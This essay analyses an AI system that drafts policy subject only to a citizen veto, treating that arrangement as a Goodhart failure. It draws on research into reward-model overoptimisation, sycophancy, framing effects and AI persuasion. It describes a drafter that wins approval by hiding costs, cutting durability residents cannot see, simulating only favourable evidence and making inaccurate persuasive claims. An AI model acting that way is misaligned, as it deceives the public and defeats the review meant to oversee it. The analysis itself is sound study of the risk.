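# Drafting policy to win citizen approval as a Goodhart failure

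## What does it mean to treat citizen approval as a measure of public benefit?

A government that lets an AI system write its laws or policies needs some check on what the system writes. One obvious check is citizen consent, where the people who will live under a draft read it and either let it stand or reject it. Passing this review then serves as evidence that a policy does the public some good. That evidence may get weaker, though, once the AI system starts writing in order to pass. Economists and computer scientists call this a Goodhart failure, in which a measure tracks something well enough until a person or machine starts optimizing for the measure itself.

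### The arrangement

An AI system, the drafter, receives a problem and writes a complete policy for it, along with any summary and supporting material that citizens will see. During a review period, citizens can examine the proposal and vote to reject it, but they can't amend it or propose their own. If a majority rejects the proposal, it fails, and the drafter may submit another version. Otherwise, it becomes law. In the pure form of this arrangement, no one else, such as a minister or committee, has to review or approve it.

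Suppose a city on a river has its AI draft a flood-protection plan. The plan includes a waterfront embankment, a pumping station, a ban on new building in the lowest-lying streets, and thirty years of borrowing. Residents get the full text, a short summary and thirty days to reject the plan. The city wants a plan that keeps water out of people's homes for decades, at a price they would think fair if they understood it well, but on day thirty it has only a count of objections.

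The count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, which is public benefit. Public benefit means how well the policy serves the people it affects over its whole life, by the standards they would hold if they were well informed. Nobody can measure that on day thirty. It may take a serious flood to find out, and even then people will argue about what would have happened without the embankment.

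The voting rule also affects how informative the count is. If rejecting a plan takes a majority of all residents, everyone who never opened the document counts in the plan's favor. If it takes a majority of the votes cast, a small, angry group can defeat a plan that most people would have been happy with. Approval, here meaning the verdict citizens give at review, can therefore reflect anything from enthusiasm to being unaware of the plan.

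### Why it looks democratic

Philip Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, distinguishes two kinds of control that a people can have over its laws. Authorial control is control over what the laws propose in the first place, which citizens exercise through referendums or by electing representatives who compete to come up with policies. Editorial control is the power to challenge what someone else has written and get it changed or struck out, as a newspaper editor does with a contributor's article. Pettit wants a democracy to have both, because he thinks its job is to make government follow reasons that the public shares. In the AI arrangement, citizens hand over authorial control and keep a version of editorial control. This has a respectable precedent in James Harrington, a seventeenth-century English republican whom Pettit mentions. Harrington wanted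 a small senate to propose measures and a more popular assembly to accept or reject them, and the AI arrangement looks much like his scheme with an AI system in place of the senate.

A majority veto matches Pettit's own idea less closely, because his editors are individuals and groups who can take a complaint to an impartial adjudicator. The veto doesn't help the forty households that lose out from the flood plan.

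Pettit also observes that editors control many articles they never change, because writers foresee their reactions and censor themselves. He calls this inhibitory control and considers it one of the ways ordinary people keep some control over government. A drafter that foresees residents' objections is under the same sort of control. But it can respond to a foreseen objection by fixing the fault or by making the fault harder to see, and either will get the plan approved.

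### Where approval and benefit part

Approval is probably some evidence that a plan benefits the public, because residents know which streets flood, pay the taxes, and will have to live behind the embankment. They will probably reject a plan that plainly harms most of them. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet also published a statistical argument that a majority can be much more reliable than its individual members. If 1,001 residents vote, each has a 55 per cent chance of judging the plan correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

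The same arithmetic also works in reverse. If something lowers each resident's chance of being right to 45 per cent, the majority gets it wrong more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Residents' judgments are also unlikely to be independent when everybody has read the same summary by the same drafter. Approval is therefore only as reliable as the information behind it. In the flood plan, that information can fail because of what the drafter tells residents, when the effects arrive, or what residents can check.

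Most residents won't read the full plan, so they vote on the summary. The summary can open with the new riverside park and leave the borrowing to the last page without saying anything false. Voting also closes after thirty days, while the repayments run for thirty years and the pumps will wear out partway through, so residents can only judge a forecast of the costs. Some parts of the plan are too technical for almost any resident to assess. The height of the embankment, for example, depends on an estimate of how bad a once-in-a-century flood would be, and a resident without training in hydrology couldn't tell whether that estimate is sound, even after studying it for the full thirty days.

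These problems overlap somewhat (a late cost is often hard to check as well), and all of them can arise without an AI system, since human planners can also write flattering summaries. Approval can still be a decent guide as long as the proposals that reach citizens differ mostly in how good they are, rather than in how well someone has tailored them to the review.

### Goodhart's law, and its version in AI training

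Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Economists had found a seemingly stable statistical relationship between the amount of money in the economy and variables such as interest rates and incomes. Policymakers hoped to use the relationship for control, but it broke down. Goodhart concluded that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The wording most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That is probably too strong as a universal rule, since a measure can become less reliable without becoming useless.

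The harder someone searches for policies that will win approval, the less reliable approval tends to become as a measure of public benefit. AI researchers call the intensity of this search optimisation pressure. A drafter applies very little if it writes one flood plan and submits it, but a great deal if it writes ten thousand, predicts the vote on each and submits the top scorer. That plan may have scored highest because of its merits or because it has flaws that residents would fail to notice.

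Developers of language models already do something similar. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. They can't judge every answer the model produces in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. Developers then adjust the language model until the reward model scores its answers highly. The score is a proxy for human preferences, which are themselves a proxy for the quality of an answer. If a city trained its policy-drafting model on a model of how residents vote, predicted votes would likewise be a proxy for actual votes, which are a proxy for public benefit.

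One known side effect is sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to affirm what a person believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, a review of the field, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) trace it to raters, who tend to reward replies that echo their own sentiments. Models then end up favouring views the user may share, even when those views are untrue. It is less clear whether an AI that drafts policy would pick up the same habit from voters. Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which an AI drafts policies, citizens can veto them, and researchers later check how the policies turned out, so the risk has to be judged from related settings, such as chatbots.

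### How far AI drafting has gone

AI systems already draft law, though not on these terms. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, passed an ordinance to stop the city charging residents to replace stolen water meters. A councilman, Ramiro Rosário, had asked ChatGPT to write it and revealed this only later, according to an Associated Press report in The Independent. His prompt was 289 characters long. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) adds that the council's vote was unanimous and that the mayor had signed the bill before Rosário disclosed how it was written. The councillors had at least been able to debate and change the text.

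The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious national plan. In April 2025 the government set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to bring AI into the drafting, review and amendment of laws, and officials expected the system to automate 70 per cent of lawmaking, according to The Express Tribune's *UAE becomes first country to use AI to write laws* (2025). A government white paper followed in January 2026. *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, describes a live digital model of the country's regulation that would monitor data and propose amendments. The white paper describes AI as an assistant and leaves final authority with human judgement, according to Nandkeolyar's *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos*. The system still seems some way from finished. In November 2026 the Emirati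 newspaper Al Bayan reported in *مريم الحمادي* (2026) that the government was still developing it.

The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write federal regulations with Google's Gemini and have staff check the output. The department's general counsel told colleagues that drafting a rule should take no more than 20 minutes, and that a complete draft could be ready for White House regulatory review within 30 days of the first idea. One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time.

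Congressional staff and outside groups also draft bills with Claude and ChatGPT, which lawyers in the House Office of Legislative Counsel then have to repair. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, repeats a claim reported by Politico that these repairs take the office longer than writing the bills from scratch would. The claim comes from one unnamed adviser, so it's hard to know how typical this is. Still, the office has 78 attorneys who check legislation full-time, and residents with thirty days and a summary would be much less able to check a draft.

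The evidence elsewhere is patchier. Unnamed British officials told Dunn (2026, *The silent coup*) that an act of parliament included text from a language model. *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* (The Economist, September 2026) mentions an analysis that found AI text in a third of the laws proposed in Norway's legislature, though this could mean anything from a sentence to a whole bill. Roberta Metsola, president of the European Parliament, accepts that AI can help draft amendments but insists that elected members stay personally responsible for every legislative decision (Kitson, 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*).

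In all of these cases the draft goes to officials or legislators, who can rewrite or drop it. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) surveys a wider set of projects for which the same is true, including an Italian system that checks bills against drafting standards and a New Zealand trial in which AI wrote first drafts of the explanatory notes to legislation. No government appears to have set up an AI drafter whose drafts are subject only to a citizen veto.

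The Emirati plan promises the public interactive platforms, which Bruce Schneier, in *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, describes as a way to give input to legislation. Giving input does not include the power to block a law. Even a fairly radical academic design leaves the final decision to a human official. *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras, 2026) proposes a set of AI agents, each of which models the preferences of one group with a stake in a regulation, and a published method for combining those preferences into a recommendation. A human regulator may turn the recommendation down but might have to explain why in public.

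## Why does a measure get worse when a drafter optimises for it?

A measure gets worse for several reasons once somebody targets it, and a city would need different remedies for them. Goodhart's law, as people usually quote it, doesn't explain these reasons. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort them into four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can't observe it directly, so accepts only options that score above a cutoff on a proxy. In the flood plan, the city is the regulator, public benefit is its goal and approval is its proxy.

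### Four ways for approval to mislead

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the city tries a hundred drafts on panels of residents and submits the one the panels like best. Some panels meet just after a storm and would approve almost anything, and some summaries happen to be nicely worded. The winner is probably a good plan, but luck probably raised its score too, so it will tend to do less good than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable, because any inexact measure contains some noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about AI systems that reason about a world they are part of, treats it as the easiest form to beat. Anyone who knows roughly how noisy approval is can mark the scores down accordingly.

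Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search reaches plans unlike any that residents have judged before. For example, residents may have rightly preferred the cheaper plans in the city's past projects because the expensive ones were mostly padding. A drafter that pushes this preference to its limit produces a plan so cheap that it has no pumping station. Perhaps the relationship between cost and quality was always curved, but past plans were too alike for anyone to notice. Or perhaps a different rule applies below a certain cost, such as the price of the smallest pump that works. Manheim and Garrabrant treat these as separate subtypes, though both leave the city without a pump.

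A drafter can also act on something that used to accompany benefit but didn't cause it, which is called causal Goodhart. Perhaps plans with long engineering annexes have done well at review and worked well in practice because planners who surveyed the riverbed carefully had more to put in the annex. A drafter that copies this pattern by adding two hundred pages of annex without a survey wins approval without providing the protection. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many that they change the wind.

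Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with aims of its own. A developer who owns land by the river, and knows that the city will choose whichever plan residents like best, can pay for a campaign praising the layout that suits him. The drafter can also be the second party, even if it has nothing against the residents. If the city rewards it for approval, and it finds a way to raise approval that the city hadn't thought of, the result may resemble what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

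These forms often occur together, and people disagree about the boundaries between them. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" doesn't feel like what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because pure noise can make approval a less accurate measure without making it a bad target.

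### Picking the best of a hundred drafts

A small calculation shows why. Suppose each draft has a benefit B and an approval A = B + E, where E is the error in residents' judgement. Suppose also that B and E are independent and that each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A draft with B = 0 is then average, and one with B = 2 is better than about 98 per cent of drafts.

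If the drafter writes 100 drafts and submits the one with the highest approval, that draft will on average score about 3.5 on approval and 1.8 on benefit. Half of its approval score is luck, so the plan delivers less benefit than its approval suggests. The city still does much better than it would by picking a draft at random, and the chance that the winner is worse than an average draft is only about one in a hundred. If the city could observe benefit directly, it could choose a plan with a benefit of 2.5. Searching through more drafts increases both the benefit and the gap between approval and benefit. The best of 10,000 drafts scores about 5.4 on approval and 2.7 on benefit.

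Luck accounts for half the winner's score here because benefit and error vary equally. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal errors: the real share of the winner's score is the variance of benefit divided by the sum of the variances of benefit and error. If residents' errors had three times the standard deviation of benefit, only a tenth of the score would be real, and the highest-scoring of 100 drafts would have a benefit of about 0.8, which is small for so many drafts but still positive. Marking the scores down by the right fraction corrects the city's expectations but doesn't change which draft wins, unless approval is noisier for some drafts than for others.

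So noise of this kind can waste most of a drafter's effort, but it can't make the effort counterproductive. For harder optimisation to make policy worse, something in the calculation has to change.

### When a few errors are very large

If the errors in approval as a measure of benefit follow a bell curve, very large errors are so rare that a drafter will almost never come across one. Errors can also be heavy-tailed, with extreme values that are uncommon but still occur, as in financial returns. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if error is independent of benefit and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the drafts that clear a very high bar for approval are on average no better than drafts in general. With enough searching, the city therefore gets no more benefit on average than it would from a random draft.

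If errors are bell-shaped, a draft that scores 10 for approval most likely has about 5 points of benefit and 5 of error, because 10 points of either alone is far less likely. Suppose instead that the distribution of benefit stays the same, but the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. An error above 10 then occurs about once in a thousand drafts, while a benefit above 5 together with an error above 5 occurs about twice in a billion. Nearly every draft that scores above 10 is therefore an ordinary draft with a huge error. The average benefit is about 0.3 for drafts that score above 10 and about 0.03 for those that score above 100, so among the top drafts, higher approval indicates lower benefit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives the same negative relationship for errors that follow a power law with a thicker tail than benefit.

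In the flood plan, a huge error might come from a draft that names the embankment after a much-loved local footballer who has just died. Residents might approve it overwhelmingly, however good or bad the engineering is. A vote share can't exceed 100 per cent, so errors in the vote can't strictly be heavy-tailed, though errors in the scores from a model that predicts votes could be. Nobody seems to have measured which kind of error voters make about policy.

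For AI reward models, the evidence so far points to the milder kind. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of sampled texts with two open reward models, and the scores mostly followed a bell curve, with one ambiguous result. They also searched for texts with extreme scores from one of the models, and gained very little. But they couldn't search every possible text, and they think future reward signals could well be heavy-tailed.

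Independence is probably the shakier assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which light tails don't help, because the size of the error depends on how good the option is. In a flood-plan version, residents judge very good and very bad plans perfectly but misjudge middling ones, with errors twice as spread out as benefit. They overrate middling plans as often as they underrate them, so approval is accurate on average. Yet the most approved of a hundred drafts would nearly always be a middling plan that residents overrated, and searching through more drafts would not get the city an excellent one.

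Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption that error is independent of benefit. They find that if both are bell-shaped and benefit varies more than error, benefit keeps rising with approval however the two are correlated. Approval gradually loses its ability to rank the top drafts, but they call this benign because it does no harm. When error varies more than benefit, benefit can fall as approval rises. Suppose errors have twice the standard deviation of benefit and a correlation of −0.75 with it, meaning that residents tend to overrate the worse plans. Each extra point of approval then comes with a quarter of a point less benefit. They also construct a case with heavy-tailed errors, again largest for the worst options, in which optimising for approval drives benefit down to its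 minimum.

### Moving money out of what residents can't see

A strong negative correlation between quality and flattery arises naturally when the two compete for the same budget. So far the drafter has only picked among finished drafts, but it can also redesign a plan by moving resources from things residents don't notice to things they do.

Suppose the drafter has a budget of 10 to split among three uses. Visible works (v) include the riverside park and the embankment wall. Durability (d) covers deep foundations and spare parts for the pumps, and presentation (p) covers the artist's impressions, the summary and the open days. Residents benefit from visible works and durability, so their benefit is B = √v + √d. They can judge visible works and presentation but not durability, so their approval is A = √v + √p. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since the first million spent on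 pumps does more good than the fifth.

| Visible works | Durability | Presentation | Approval | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4.00 | 3.41 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.24 | 3.12 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4.47 | 2.24 |

The plan that is best for residents gets the lowest approval in the table. If the drafter starts from an equal split and maximises approval, approval rises from 3.65 to 4.47 while benefit falls from 3.65 to 2.24. Benefit falls faster as the drafter cuts more durability. Cutting durability from 3.33 to 2 lowers benefit by 0.24, whereas cutting the last unit lowers it by 0.89. Approval rises at each step, so the city would see nothing wrong.

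Optimising for approval could also increase benefit at first. Suppose the drafter begins with a clumsy plan that spends 1 on visible works, 3 on durability and 6 on presentation. Moving 2.5 from presentation to visible works raises approval from 3.45 to 3.74 and benefit from 2.73 to 3.60. Once the drafter has removed such waste, it can raise approval further only by cutting spending on durability. By then, the city might have good reason to trust the drafter because it has seen the early improvements.

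These numbers depend on the square roots, but the loss of durability is more general. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a person who cares about several attributes and gives a machine a proxy that counts only some of them. They prove that if the machine's optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends up at the lowest value it can take. This is because, if durability were still above its minimum, the drafter could give up a little of it to gain more of something the proxy counts, so the optimisation wouldn't have finished.

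The theorem assumes that the person always prefers more of each attribute, that the attributes compete for limited resources, that each has a minimum, and that the machine keeps optimising until the proxy is as high as possible. The flood example differs in one respect, because its proxy counts presentation, which has no value to residents, whereas everything the proxy counts in the theorem's model has some value to the person. The reasoning still works, since it only requires that the drafter can raise approval by sacrificing durability. Money spent on presentation is a second loss, in addition to the lost durability.

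Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, though, that an attribute at its floor may not be a bad outcome. How bad it is depends partly on where the floor is. A city with a strict building code has a high floor, while a city that would let the wall collapse in a serious flood has a very low one. They also have a theorem on when a proxy can make people arbitrarily worse off. It requires that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor, and that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Whichever two of these the proxy counted, optimising it eventually left overall utility lower than at the start.

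A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can earn a large reward by reaching a goal, but it then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives even a twentieth of that reward for an intermediate step, the agent maximises the proxy by staying at that step forever. Similarly, if residents gave a little approval to every feasibility study, a drafter that maximised average approval over the years might keep commissioning studies and never build the embankment, because finishing it would leave residents with nothing to approve for a long time.

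### What happened in AI training

The best-known measurements of this effect come from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI in 2022, on models much weaker than today's. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used this "gold" model to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the results. Finally, they optimised a language model to score highly on a proxy and measured how its gold score changed.

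They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, much like the flood drafter with its hundred drafts. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To put both on a common scale, the researchers used KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R fitted these curves:

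- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets how quickly the gold score rises at the start, and β sets how quickly the gains erode. The gold score first rises and then falls, while the proxy score mostly keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

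But the fall can be very slow, because in best-of-n sampling the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the peak came at 1,000 answers, the formula implies it would take about 50 billion to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model because each training step builds on the last. Larger proxy models and more training data both reduced the damage, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but didn't reach its peak any sooner.

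Under the simple normal model the gold score would never fall, so noise alone can't explain these curves. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues suggest a compatible explanation, that the answers a proxy overrates most tend to have features people dislike, which would break the independence assumption.

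It is less clear how much of this applies to a city. The gold model corresponds to residents' actual votes and the proxy to a prediction of those votes, so the experiment measures what happens when a drafter exploits mistakes in the prediction. It leaves out residents' own mistakes. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, since human raters may prefer answers that only appear to be what they want. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable systems.

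Later work has mostly confirmed the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model, though GPT-4 judged the outputs. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n sampling overoptimises when n is large and the reward model's error stays fixed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches that a high score from a reward model is not enough evidence that a system is good.

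The main revision concerns how much feedback a given amount of optimisation needs. Gao and colleagues had found that more data helps but couldn't find a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K is well past log M, further optimisation gains nothing and may do harm. They tested the log M part of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted well (R² between 0.95 and 0.99). For the smallest proxy models, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth with more data is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They didn't test the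 formula on human preferences either.

If the square root is right, collecting more feedback is a very inefficient way to make optimisation safer. To double the achievable gain, a city would have to go from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Even a thousand would be hard to collect, because a city that votes on four plans a year learns about only four plans, however many residents take part. To train a drafter on approval, it would probably need surveys or simulated residents.

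Aouad and colleagues also describe a more pessimistic model, from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). In this model, an agent optimises an imperfect objective over a very large space of outcomes, and the result is catastrophic with high probability. A drafter working on a flood plan has fewer ways to go wrong than that agent, but one with authority over all of a city's policy would have many more.

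### When optimising approval stays harmless

Optimising for approval is safest when errors are light-tailed and unrelated to benefit, as in the first calculation. Kwa and colleagues prove that higher approval then keeps bringing higher benefit, and that benefit grows without limit if it has no upper bound. A city comes closest to this case when its drafts are all of a familiar kind and the drafter has no control over what residents read about them. Some correlation between error and benefit is also tolerable, as long as residents don't overrate the worse plans too strongly.

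A city can also protect the things that approval leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine can't change the omitted attributes, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. In the budget example, a ban on presentation wouldn't be enough, because the drafter would put all 10 into visible works and still none into durability, for a benefit of 3.16, which is worse than the equal split. If the city also reserved 5 for durability, the drafter would spend the other 5 on visible works and residents would get the best plan available. But the city has to know that durability needs protecting and how much to reserve for it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this is hard when the list of things that matter is long and partly unknown.

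They also prove that people can keep gaining from an imperfect proxy if they replace it often enough. At each stage, the proxy must include whatever people currently care about most, and the machine must make only small changes and not waste resources. This requires people to see the current state of things before they choose the next proxy. Residents can't do that if they vote only once on an embankment that may not face a serious flood for twenty years.

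Finally, the drafter can search less. A modest amount of optimisation helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments even when the proxy was poor, so a drafter that writes ten flood plans and submits the most popular probably helps residents. But it is hard to know when to stop, because approval keeps rising after benefit has started to fall. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak only because they had the gold model to check against. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking a trained system against fresh human judgements, but in a city those judgements would just be more approval ratings, so the city would need other evidence, such as engineers' inspections or the record of earlier plans in real floods. Without that evidence, it could still cap the search with, say, a KL penalty or a quantilizer (a system that picks at random from the better options), but it would be guessing where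 to set the cap.

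## How much approval can wording and selective evidence add?

In the budget example, the drafter improved presentation by cutting durability. But a drafter can also improve presentation with almost no such sacrifice, by leaving the plan unchanged and changing only what residents learn about it. It can choose the wording, which facts to stress, or what evidence to produce.

Equivalence framing means stating the same fact in different words. Suppose the river has a 1 per cent chance each year of rising above the embankment. The summary could say that the embankment has a 74 per cent chance of keeping the river out for the full thirty years of the loan, or that the river has a 26 per cent chance of coming over the top before residents finish paying. Both statements are true, but the plan would probably get fewer votes with the second.

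Emphasis framing means stressing some true facts over others, as in the summary that opens with the riverside park and leaves the borrowing to the last page.

The drafter may also control which evidence exists. If it simulates a moderate flood and never a severe one, nobody finds out how the embankment would hold up in a severe one. This is the hardest of the three to defend against, because a careful resident can work out 26 per cent from 74 per cent and find the loan in the full text, but can't look up a simulation that nobody ran.

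### What the wording of a ballot can do

In the classic experiment on equivalence framing, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1981 asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the safer programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. When it was described as letting 400 die, 22 per cent chose it. The Journalist's Resource describes this work as the foundation of a large literature on how small changes in wording alter decisions while the facts stay the same.

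Real ballot wordings usually mix equivalence and emphasis, and their effects look smaller. In a 2014 study, Hastings and Cann asked people to vote on a measure titled either "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry" or "Protect Marriage". About 39 per cent voted for it under the first title and slightly more than 50 per cent under the second, according to The Journalist's Resource. These were not real votes, but a 12-point difference is still enough to decide most referendums.

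Other information can shrink the effect of wording. In the summer of 2010, political scientists showed about 6,100 Americans different wordings of two ballot measures, one on same-sex marriage and one on public funding of abortion. The wording changed how people said they would vote, but it had much less effect on those who also saw which prominent interest groups supported or opposed the measure. Someone who knows that a group they trust opposes a plan needs the summary less.

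In 2010 a court ordered changes to the ballot language of two California propositions, but Fresno County accidentally kept the old wording while the rest of the state used the new one. Binder, Childers and Johnson (2015) compared the actual votes in *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior*. They conclude that wording affects the outcome when a measure gets relatively little attention. They found no statistically significant effect for Proposition 23, a fiercely contested attempt to overturn the state's global-warming law. One county and two propositions are a small basis for a general rule, but the result agrees with the survey experiment.

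Campaigns can also change votes directly. In *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups*, Rogers and Middleton studied a 2008 mail campaign in Oregon. The experiment assigned precincts at random and included about 18 per cent of the state's households. The mailings changed how people voted but not how many voted. The results suggest that two initiatives would have passed if nobody had campaigned against them.

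A flood plan with a pumping station and a loan is likely to be one of the quiet measures. The arrangement also gives no one the job of opposing the plan. In ordinary referendums, people with a stake in the outcome watch the wording closely. *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast*, an article in the conservative Daily Signal, describes several disputes from 2026, including one in which a judge called a summary "significantly misleading and likely to influence voters". A drafter that produced several policies a week would soon exhaust the people willing to go to court over a summary.

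Publishing the full text probably doesn't solve this. In 2012, the 2010 survey's team ran a smaller experiment with a conspicuous link to the full measure directly below the summary. Only 6 per cent of participants clicked on it.

### What AI persuasion adds

A ballot title is only a few words long, but an AI drafter could write several pages of explanation and then answer residents' questions for as long as they kept asking.

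*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people in total. Messages written by openly available language models changed participants' attitudes on policy, even on polarised questions such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons.

In the largest study so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after a model tried to persuade them, and the researchers compared the results with a control group. A 200-word message, about the length of a short summary of a plan, moved average agreement by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models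 moved it 41 to 52 per cent more.

A chatbot attached to the flood plan might therefore win more support than the summary alone, but the evidence is mixed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Tailoring also added less than one point in the larger British study.

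Information worked best there. Models that researchers told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But models told to supply more facts were also less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under the instruction to use information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

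The study also included a version of the best-of-n sampling that Gao and colleagues used. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 replies at each turn. For open-source models, this added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Picking among replies is probably milder optimisation than training the language model itself on simulated voters. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive settings of every kind, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with 30 per cent of claims inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

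The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. This is somewhat reassuring for a city, because it suggests that a drafter could stop making false claims without losing much approval. But a drafter selected for approval might still start making them, even if nobody wanted it to.

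The study closest to a citizen vote on a policy was published by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in *Nature* in December 2025. They tested chatbots on more than 5,800 people during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and on 500 people asked about a US ballot measure, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*. The measure would have legalised psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, reports that the chatbots shifted opinion on the measure more than opinion on candidates, by double digits on a scale from 0 to 100. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points when the chatbot argued for the measure, and that support among backers fell considerably when it argued against. The article suggests that AI may be especially persuasive in local votes,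 where people's loyalties are less fixed. The ballot-wording results also suggest that opinion is easier to shift in such votes.

An AI drafter might also be more persuasive than a human planner. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues in advance and prepared for about eight hours each. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more.

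The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. When the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words at human typing speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached with the AI's help. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under this limit and about 37 without it. Participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate. A city could therefore limit how much the drafter tells each resident, but nobody tested such a limit on written summaries, and a very short summary leaves more out.

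### Attitudes, actions and time

Most of these results concern attitudes, and a 10-point rise in average agreement doesn't mean that 10 per cent of people would change their vote. The 2026 study gives some idea of how the two relate, though only from survey answers. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

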